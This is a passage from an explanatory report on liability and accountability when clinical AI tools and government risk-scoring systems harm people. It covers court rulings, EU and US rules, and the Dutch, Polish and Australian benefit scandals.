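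So the licence protected the company by narrowing what it could be blamed for. The decision does not prevent a patient with evidence that the protocols were wrong from bringing a different case. A lawyer who sues over a recommendation should therefore claim from the start that the software was badly designed or tested, and find an expert to testify to it.

HeartWise could also still be liable, because the court revived a fraud claim over its advertising. A jury could find that Sampson had relied on the company's website. In its brochure, HeartWise promised to eliminate "months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis", but it told the court that its programme only screened people. The judges did not decide whether the advertising was false. One dissented on this claim, pointing out that Sampson had written on a clinic form that he heard about the programme from his sister. The court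 also revived the negligence claims against the doctors and the clinic, because they had never asked the trial court to dismiss those claims. No court had yet decided whether the doctors were negligent.

### Clauses that move the loss

Besides dividing tasks, as clause 2.4 did, a contract can divide financial liability between the hospital and the developer. In an indemnification clause, one party promises to cover another party's losses, so a hospital may agree to repay a developer for any award the developer must pay a patient. Another common clause caps what the hospital can recover from the developer, often at an amount linked to the price of the software.

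Suppose a jury awards the man with diabetes $2 million and finds the developer 60% at fault, the hospital 30% and the doctor 10%.

| Contract between hospital and developer | Developer bears | Hospital bears | Doctor bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special clause | $1.2 million | $0.6 million | $0.2 million |
| Hospital indemnifies the developer | $0 | $1.8 million | $0.2 million |
| Hospital pays the whole award first, and can recover at most $0.1 million from the developer | $0.1 million | $1.7 million | $0.2 million |

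The situation in the last row can arise in states where a patient may collect the whole award from any one of the parties at fault. That party then has to recover the others' shares.

A contract that shifts liability from the developer to the hospital doesn't reduce the patient's award, because he didn't sign it. But it can weaken the developer's financial reason to fix the software, and the hospital that ends up paying can't retrain the model. It can also slow the lawsuit. Cohen warns that the parties may blame one another and sue each other over indemnification. A hospital could reasonably accept such a clause in return for a lower price if it knew how often the software was wrong, but without that figure it can't estimate the risk it is taking on.

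### When software escapes device regulation

A patient's lawyer would like to know whether anybody tested the software before the hospital bought it. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and these can include software. But in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some decision support software. To qualify, software has to meet four conditions:

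1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a scan or a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on the software.

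The diabetes system probably meets the first three conditions, because it reads records and advises a doctor. It fails the fourth, because the doctor can't see how it reached its recommendation. Adding a sentence such as "insulin recommended because of high blood sugar" might not be enough if she still couldn't tell what the advice was based on.

A clinician who receives a sepsis alert in an emergency may have no time to review it. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA counted software as a device if it detects a life-threatening condition, such as sepsis, and alerts a clinician. The agency revised this guidance in January 2026 and became more lenient about software that offers only one recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

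The fourth condition concerns only whether clinicians are able to review the basis for a recommendation. Studies of automation bias give good reason to doubt that a busy doctor will do so every time. Yet a developer can cite the opportunity for review to avoid regulation, and later to argue in court that the doctor had everything she needed to catch the mistake. The AMA has adopted a policy of working towards standards for how such tools cite and evaluate their evidence, which could make review more realistic.

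Patients can still sue over software that is exempt from FDA review, but they will have no FDA file to consult. Federal law blocks many state lawsuits over devices that have passed the FDA's strictest review. Most AI devices, however, reach the market through a less strict review that gives their makers much less protection from such suits.

Bettelheim reports that the FDA is considering whether AI-enabled devices need a new framework. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the agency to keep its current methods for evaluating generative AI and opposes monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. The AMA has called for oversight based on risk. Whatever the agency chooses will apply only to software that counts as a medical device, which excludes much of the AI that hospitals use.

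### The European Union's new rules

If the man with diabetes lived in the European Union, his claim against the developer would soon be easier. The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems and software that runs on a remote server. The company is liable for a defect even if it was not careless.

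The directive also deals with several of the obstacles Cohen describes. A patient who presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose what it knows. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product is defective. It also presumes a defect if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, which can include rules in the EU AI Act. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient may only have to show that a defect or its causal role is likely. The company can then try to prove the opposite.

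It's unclear how much this last rule would help the man. A court that reads "likely" as "more likely than not" would still reject his claim, because 44% is less than half. The right to disclosure may help him more, because he could use it to get the corrected version and test it on his own record.

A developer also can't use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person, and it still owes full compensation if somebody else, such as a doctor, contributed to the harm. These rules would weaken a defence based on a licence like HeartWise's, though the patient would still have to show that the product was defective. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect appeared only after the product left its control. It can't use that defence if the defect comes from a software update, or the lack of a needed safety update, that was within its control.

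The directive gives the man no claim against a doctor who failed to ask about his meals, or a hospital that ignored complaints. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have made evidence about high-risk systems easier to obtain, and in some cases courts would have presumed that a party's fault caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims against doctors and hospitals therefore still depend on each country's negligence law.

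Member states can also differ in how they carry out the Product Liability Directive, which they must write into national law by 9 December 2026. Companies are normally not liable for defects that nobody could have discovered given the scientific knowledge of the time, but a country can remove or restrict this defence. A patient harmed by an unforeseen weakness in a learning system could therefore receive compensation in one member state but not in another. Software already on the market stays under the old rules, which date from 1985 and don't mention software.

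### What doctors, hospitals and companies want

On 29 October 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest physicians' group in the United States, published a framework that assigns distinct duties to physicians, developers and health care organisations. It builds on the association's earlier guidance for organisations that use clinical AI (Muoio, 2026, *Who’s responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*). According to Vaidya's summary, the AMA mainly argues that physicians shouldn't have to be the safeguard against patient harm from AI when so much of the software's development and deployment is outside their control (2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). The framework also targets developers' indemnification clauses, according to Bruce (2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*).

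Tanner bases this on the principle that accountability should fall on whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and to prevent or reduce the harm. That is the developer for the software's weakness with some ethnic groups, the hospital for the missing dialysis exception in Henderson, and the doctor for the skipped meals.

In November the AMA went further and called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patalthough the physician used it as intended. Bettelheim reports that the AMA also wanted AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. Hospitals, insurers and other organisations would be responsible for harmful errors that resulted from physicians using a product the organisation required.

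Some examples support the AMA's case. Legal and medical experts told Axios that a triage system might misjudge how ill a patient is without the attending doctor knowing. The AMA points out that a treatment recommendation might look plausible but rest on incomplete laboratory results that the doctor can't check. It would be unfair to hold the doctor liable for either error.

The phrase "as intended" is the difficulty, because the doctor who prescribes insulin without asking about meals may have used the software exactly as its instructions describe. If the law shields her, the patient loses his claim against her over the skipped meals, and suing the developer won't help him if the software worked properly. A narrower law could protect doctors only from liability for errors they couldn't reasonably have detected. But negligence law already excuses a doctor who acted as a competent colleague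 would, so the narrower law would mainly spare her the trouble of proving it. That would still help, since even a successful defence can take years.

Hospitals generally want developers to monitor how their systems perform, because many of these systems are opaque and their flaws are hard to find. This is reasonable for flaws that appear only across thousands of patients. But hospitals are much better placed than developers to notice that nurses are following an alert without examining the patient.

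The AMA's proposals on insurance and disclosure could help patients, but the shield could hurt them. Today they can sue a doctor they have met, who carries malpractice insurance. Under a broad shield, they might have to sue a software company instead and face the problems of proof that Cohen describes. A fair exchange would combine the shield with an easier claim against developers, somewhat like the European one. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Axios that courts around the country are already concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do. Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor quoted by Medical Brief, thinks the courts are well equipped to resolve the legal issues.

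Some developers accept liability voluntarily. Digital Diagnostics makes LumineticsCore, a diagnostic system that works without a physician interpreting each result. The company's founder, Michael Abramoff, says it has for years followed the AMA's recommendation that developers of autonomous AI assume liability for the system's output. This is easier to promise for a product with one well-defined task than for a general-purpose chatbot that doctors ask about anything.

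### Who pays in Utah

Utah's prescribing pilots show how quickly the question of liability can change even when the software stays the same. In the Doctronic trial, a physician verifies every renewal at first. If one of those renewals harms a patient, the patient can sue much as he would over any other prescription, because a physician reviewed his case and approved it. The physician would be judged by what a competent physician would have noticed.

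At the later stage, reviewers see only about 10% of renewals. If the software issues 10,000 renewals and 20 are wrong, reviewers will see two of the wrong ones on average. They have an 88% chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.9²⁰), so the sample is a decent way to find out that the software makes mistakes. But it does little to protect the other 18 patients, who may already have taken the drug.

None of those 18 can sue a doctor for approving the prescription, since no doctor did. They could argue that the reviewers missed a pattern in the earlier cases, or that the physicians who supervised the programme should have stopped it. But their main claim would be against the company, which would struggle to use HeartWise's defence because no clinician kept the final decision. A court would still have to decide whether to hold the company to a doctor's standard of care or treat it as the maker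 of a defective product. The acne pilot with Nolla Health, which also loosens physician review in stages, raises the same question for first prescriptions, where no doctor has already judged that the drug suits the patient.

Doctronic has taken out malpractice insurance, and Anderson said at the Newsweek event that Utah was considering shared liability. Anderson sees the insurance as a possible sign that technology companies will accept part of the liability for software that works with little supervision. The physicians who do the verifying at the first stage would presumably need their own insurance.

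Some in the medical profession would rather stop such arrangements than insure them. A resolution submitted to the AMA (2026), which cites Doctronic, would have the association draft model laws barring AI from substituting for a physician in prescribing or managing care. In *Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don’t call it doctor*, the AMA likewise distinguishes AI as a supporting tool from the practice of medicine. Public Citizen objects that physician review in Utah becomes episodic. Its objection concerns patients' safety more than doctors' role, but less review also affects compensation for injured patients, because fewer doctors share the liability and patients depend more on the company and its insurer. Doctronic raised $20 million in its October 2025 funding round, which might not cover the shortfall if several patients suffered serious injuries and the awards exceeded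 the insurance.

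## How public agencies answer for recommended decisions

A patient can usually refuse a treatment or find another doctor, but a family can't refuse a child protection investigation, and someone whose benefits have stopped can't apply to another government. The law therefore requires more of a public agency than competent work. The agency needs legal authority for what it does, it generally has to give reasons, and the person affected must be able to appeal.

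### What an agency owes

Clinicians are accountable for their decisions mostly as members of a profession. In England and Wales, every patient admitted to hospital has a named responsible consultant, each team member may be liable for their own specialty, and regulators license and discipline doctors (Morgan, Hashem and colleagues, *'Team-in-the-loop'*, 2023).

A caseworker acts in her agency's name. If she wrongly stops a tenant's housing benefit, he appeals against the agency's decision, and he can win without showing that she was careless. Even if she did her job perfectly, the decision may be unlawful because no law allowed the agency to stop a benefit on those grounds.

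Suppose the law lets an agency stop a tenant's benefit if he has hidden income, and software gives him a risk score of 19 out of 20. The score means that many people with similar records hid income, but the law requires a finding about him, so an agency that acts on the score alone may exceed its authority. If a manager lowers the cut-off score from 18 to 15, thousands more people may also lose their benefits, though no legislature has voted on the change.

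A score is also a poor reason to give for a decision. A tenant who hears that he failed to declare his wages for March can produce a payslip. He can't do much to answer a score of "19 out of 20", and the caseworker may not know enough about the software to tell him more.

A person who isn't given the reasons for a decision has little to argue about on appeal. Appeals also correct only one decision at a time. If a software fault cuts off 1,000 people, 50 of them appeal and all 50 win, the other 950 wrong decisions still stand unless someone at the agency investigates why it lost those appeals.

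### When advice becomes the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court of Justice of the European Union treats this as a ban that applies even if nobody invokes it. The ban has exceptions for contracts, for explicit consent and for decisions authorised by a law that protects people's rights. A public agency will usually need the last of these. The person must then at least be able to give their view, challenge the decision and get a human to intervene. According to the GDPR's preamble, such a decision should not concern a child.

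In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling, the CJEU made it harder for an agency to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having a clerk approve whatever the software recommends. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman, OQ, a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. The company gave OQ her score and a rough explanation of how it calculates scores, but it kept the details secret and argued that its customers make the actual decisions.

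The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always leads banks to refuse a loan. On that basis, the CJEU ruled that producing a score on which the lender "draws strongly" is itself an automated decision. Such scoring is therefore unlawful unless an exception applies.

The judges wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank couldn't, because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated it. A public agency that buys scores from a company is in much the same position as the bank. An agency that calculates its own scores could explain both how it calculated them and how it used them, so the gap is smaller, but the judges' broad reading of "decision" should still apply.

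As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the result depends on a factual finding about what lenders do with low scores. An agency would need similar figures about its own staff, specifically how often they override scores that count against people. The overall agreement rate can mislead. Suppose software scores 10,000 people and rates 500 of them high-risk, and staff override half of those 500 scores but none of the others. Staff then agree with the software in 97.5% of all cases and seem to approve its scores automatically, even though they reject half of the high-risk ones. In Allegheny County, staff investigated about two-thirds of the families whom the screening tool flagged as high-risk, so a court applying the European test would find the case hard to decide.

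The ruling doesn't settle how a court should treat an official who checks every file and rarely departs from the software's recommendations because she agrees with them.

### Polish clerks who rarely changed the result

In 2014 Poland began sorting unemployed people into three groups, which determined the kinds of help they could get. A clerk asked each person a set of questions, and software assigned a group based on the answers and on facts such as age, disability and time out of work. About a third of people were assigned to the third group, which qualified for very little help.

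The clerk could change the result. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights organisation, obtained figures showing that clerks did so in 0.58% of cases across all three groups. Even if every change had involved somebody in the third group, clerks would have changed fewer than 2% of that group's results. Under the SCHUFA test, which came years later, the software's result would very probably have counted as the decision.

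The figure doesn't measure how many results were wrong. But Panoptykon's explanations for it have little to do with accuracy. It says clerks were short of time, feared trouble with their supervisors if a change they made turned out badly, and believed the software was objective.

The clerk officially made the decision, but the labour ministry had largely determined it in advance by writing the questions and the scoring rules. The ministry was also best placed to see how seldom clerks changed the results. In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled that an act of parliament, not a minister's regulation, had to set out which data the system could use. The government abolished the profiling in 2019. The system ended because it lacked proper legal authority, and the ruling did not settle whether a clerk who changes one result in 170 is making a decision at all. No general scheme followed to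 compensate people who had gone without training or a subsidised job, and no official appears to have been punished.

### What the agency has to explain

A person who wants to challenge a score has to know what it was based on. In Austria, a mobile phone operator relied on an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria when it refused a customer, CK, a contract that would have cost her €10 a month. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic data, and it sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good, which seemed inconsistent with the refusal.

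In February 2025 the CJEU ruled that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The company can't satisfy this right by handing over a formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither would be concise and intelligible. It must explain which personal data it used and how. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press summary of the ruling, suggests explaining how far different data would have changed the result.

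For the tenant with the housing benefit, such an explanation might be: "If you had returned one form late instead of three, your score would have been 12, and we would not have stopped your benefit." He could then check whether he returned three forms late. But many changes to his record might have lowered the score, and the agency can choose which one to mention. If living at a different address would have lowered it just as much, the software may be penalising his neighbourhood, but he would not learn this from an explanation that mentioned only the late forms.

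Companies often refuse to explain scores, arguing that the method is a trade secret. Under the ruling, a company that makes this argument must show the information to a court or the data protection authority, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. A country can't automatically deny the right whenever an explanation would reveal a trade secret, as Austrian law generally did.

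This right to an explanation applies to automated decisions within the meaning of Article 22. If a caseworker really makes the decision herself, the agency may owe the tenant much less information about the score. Agencies therefore have a reason to describe their software as advisory, and the tenant may need the information he is requesting to prove that it does more than advise.

The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22 as part of a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, the member states dropped the change in an early compromise draft. They agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating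 stance* reports that they will next negotiate with the other EU institutions. Article 22 and both rulings therefore remain in force for now.

### Dutch parents whose files were selected

Starting in 2013, the Dutch tax authority, which also pays childcare benefits, used a risk model to score applications, and officials manually reviewed those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. The officials received no explanation of why an application had scored highly. Parents under review could lose their payments while they tried to prove that they had done nothing wrong.

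Careful reviewers could not have made this selection fair. Suppose 5% of applications contain a mistake, whatever the parents' nationality, and the agency reviews 100 of 1,000 applications from Dutch parents and 300 of 1,000 from foreign parents. Reviewers who judge every file correctly will find five mistakes in the first group and 15 in the second. The agency's records will then show three times as many mistakes by foreign parents, and a model trained on those records may give them even higher scores. Each reviewer's decision can be correct even though Dutch parents with the same mistakes are never caught.

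The penalty was the main reason families were ruined. The authority often demanded back a whole year's benefit, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, because of a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. Appeals didn't help much, because the country's highest administrative court upheld this all-or-nothing approach until 2019. Apart from the parents flagged by the risk model, many came under suspicion because investigators suspected their childcare agency of fraud.

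Individual officials decided the cases, but they applied a policy that ministers, parliament and the courts had all accepted. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a senior legal adviser at the authority, warned in a memo that it had acted improperly towards a group of parents and should compensate them. Her superiors didn't act on the memo. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020) that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned in January 2021. Mark Rutte, the prime minister, returned to office after the next election.

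The state has offered affected parents at least €30,000 each, and the total cost runs to billions of euros. The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data, which moved public money from one part of the state to another. Prosecutors decided not to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority. Ministers faced the political sanction and taxpayers bore the cost, while the officials who had chosen the risk factors largely escaped both.

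### Australians who had to disprove a debt

Australia's Robodebt scheme compared the income that people had reported to the welfare agency with their annual income in tax records. Staff used to investigate differences themselves, often by contacting employers. After the government began automating this work in 2015, people had to explain the differences. If they couldn't, the software often divided their annual income equally across the year's 26 fortnights to calculate a debt.

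A simplified example shows the mistake. Suppose a man earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses his job and claims a benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights. The benefit is A$600 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar he earns above A$100. He earned nothing while claiming, so he was entitled to the full amount. Averaging spreads his A$26,000 over the whole year and gives him an imaginary income of A$1,000 in every fortnight. The software then calculates that he should have received only

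600 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$150

a fortnight, and it bills him for 13 × 450 = A$5,850. He owes nothing, but to prove it he may have to find payslips from years ago.

The law required the agency to assess income fortnight by fortnight, so a debt based only on an average had no legal basis. Government lawyers had warned of this in 2014, before the scheme began. In 2017 members of an appeals tribunal ruled against the method in several cases. The department did not appeal, and because the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, few other people could learn of the rulings. The scheme continued until 2019, when the government conceded a case in the Federal Court.

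By then the government had claimed about A$1.76 billion from roughly 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. It refunded the money and paid A$112 million in a first settlement. In 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

Unlike the other two cases, this one led to an inquiry that named people. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) found that Scott Morrison, the social services minister in 2015, had allowed the cabinet to be misled about whether the scheme needed a change in the law. It also found that Kathryn Campbell, who headed the department that ran the scheme, knew the proposal was misleading and stayed silent. Morrison rejected the findings against him. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission concluded that 12 current and former officials had broken the civil service's code of conduct 97 times in all, but it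 could penalise only those who still worked in the civil service.

A ban on fully automated decisions might have stopped Australia's Robodebt scheme, or at least forced parliament to authorise it. It would have done less in the Netherlands, where officials reviewed the files. In Poland, its effect would have depended on whether a court treated the decisions as automated despite the clerk's involvement. Human review also had a different fault in each country. Polish clerks rarely used their power to change a result, Dutch reviewers couldn't see why they had been given a file, and Australia removed the people who used to ask employers what had happened.

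### What the EU AI Act requires

The GDPR regulates the use of personal data, while the EU AI Act regulates how companies design certain software and how organisations use it. The Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those that public authorities use to decide whether people qualify for essential benefits and services, or to reduce or reclaim those benefits. A model like the Dutch one would probably fall into this category. A score for screening reports of child neglect is harder to classify, because the Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't name child protection and an investigation isn't really a benefit.

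Article 14, on human oversight, requires a developer to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and shut it down. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions explicitly. Awareness is a modest goal, since training did not fully protect the physicians in Pakistan from wrong advice. A developer could meet this requirement with a warning even if the warning didn't change anyone's decisions.

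Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system and, in many cases, tell people that it is helping to make decisions about them. The Polish clerks had the authority to change a result, but an agency that gives clerks no time to use that authority arguably doesn't give them the support that Article 26 requires. Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. That may be too short, since Dutch parents fought for years before anyone explained why they were under suspicion.

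Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system, for most of the systems on the list. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The person doesn't have to show that the decision was fully automated, so the right could help the tenant whose caseworker made up her own mind after seeing his score.

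The duties in Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply to systems like these from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, which include public benefits, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, it is 2 August 2028. Under the Act as first adopted, public authorities also had until August 2030 to make older systems comply.

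The postponement doesn't mention the part of the Act that contains Article 86, so the article has formally applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are among those postponed. An agency could therefore argue that Article 86 covers no systems until December 2027.

The amendments also weakened a duty already in force. Developers and deployers used to have to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that they now only have to support staff in developing that understanding, and need not guarantee any particular level of it.

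### Does human oversight make a bad tool acceptable?

Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms in government, thinks laws like these mistakenly rely on oversight that people mostly can't perform. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he compared what 41 policies expect of people with the evidence on what people can do. He concluded that people follow wrong advice and often make the result worse when they override the software.

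More importantly, Green argues that oversight rules can do harm even when agencies follow them. Having a clerk review a flawed tool's results makes the tool seem safe, so an agency can adopt a tool it could not otherwise defend using. If something goes wrong, the clerk who approved the result takes the blame instead of the agency and the vendor.

He would put the burden on institutions instead. Before adopting a tool, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm for that decision at all and show evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the tool only with democratic approval.

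Poland's labour ministry could have run such a test cheaply by giving 20 clerks 50 old files each, with the wrong group assigned in 100 of the 1,000 files, and counting how many of those errors the clerks corrected. If they had corrected five, the ministry could not honestly have called the clerks a safeguard.

One reply is that oversight fails for reasons agencies can fix. Sterz and colleagues, in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), argue that an overseer needs enough power to change the outcome, enough information about the situation, self-control, and suitable intentions. This list helps diagnose failures, such as the Dutch reviewers' lack of information. But an agency can go through the list and still be wrong about whether its staff catch errors, so it doesn't replace Green's test.

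The evidence is also less bleak for teams than for individuals. Morgan and colleagues note that much oversight in hospitals comes from groups whose members question one another's reasoning, while people debating AI tend to picture a single person "in the loop". In Colorado, teams that discussed each family and could see a risk score chose better than teams without a score. Green can accept this, since his proposal requires only evidence. But the Colorado evidence came from a county using its tool, and a strict rule requiring proof before adoption would have prevented the trial. Agencies therefore need permission to run limited pilots with an end date and a comparison group.

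Democratic approval can also fail to stop a bad system. Poland's parliament passed the law that introduced profiling, and Australia's cabinet approved Robodebt on the basis of a misleading proposal. If the public votes on a tool based on the agency's own description of it, the vote could give a bad system more legitimacy than a clerk's signature would. Green's procedure therefore needs someone outside the agency who can see the legal advice and the test results.

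His argument is strongest when reviewers see little besides the score. It is weaker for call screeners who have spoken to the caller, because they have evidence of their own. Even with such evidence, an agency that hasn't tested its reviewers doesn't know how strongly the argument applies to them.

### New federal money for child welfare tools

The United States is meanwhile funding more software that helps child welfare agencies make decisions. On 28 May 2026, the Administration for Children and Families, part of the federal health department, offered grants for such software (*ACF Announces $6 Million for States to Pilot Predictive Analytics*, 2026). It wants states to take up uses that counties have tried. In August the agency chose ten recipients: eight states, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation, according to OFA Peer TA's *ACF Awards $6 Million to 10 Jurisdictions*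 (2026).

*Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026), from the Administration for Children and Families, offers each three-year project between $400,000 and $600,000. The agency is particularly interested in tools for handling hotline calls, flagging high-risk cases during investigations and matching children with foster families, among other uses. Recipients must monitor their models, check whether the risk thresholds suit the area and consider when staff should be able to override them. They are also expected to involve families in design and oversight.

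These terms cover some of what Green asks for, but in a different order. The recipients build, use and evaluate the tool within the same project, so they may not have evidence that staff can catch its errors until after it has affected families. That is defensible for a pilot if the agency is willing to stop, but stopping will be harder once a whole state uses the tool every day.

One of the general conditions bars recipients, as far as the law permits, from spending the money on diversity, equity and inclusion activities, including research on them. It is unclear whether this would prevent the evaluations from studying racial gaps like those in Allegheny County. If it did, a state could use the money to test how well its scores predict removals, but not whether Black and white families with the same score get the same treatment.
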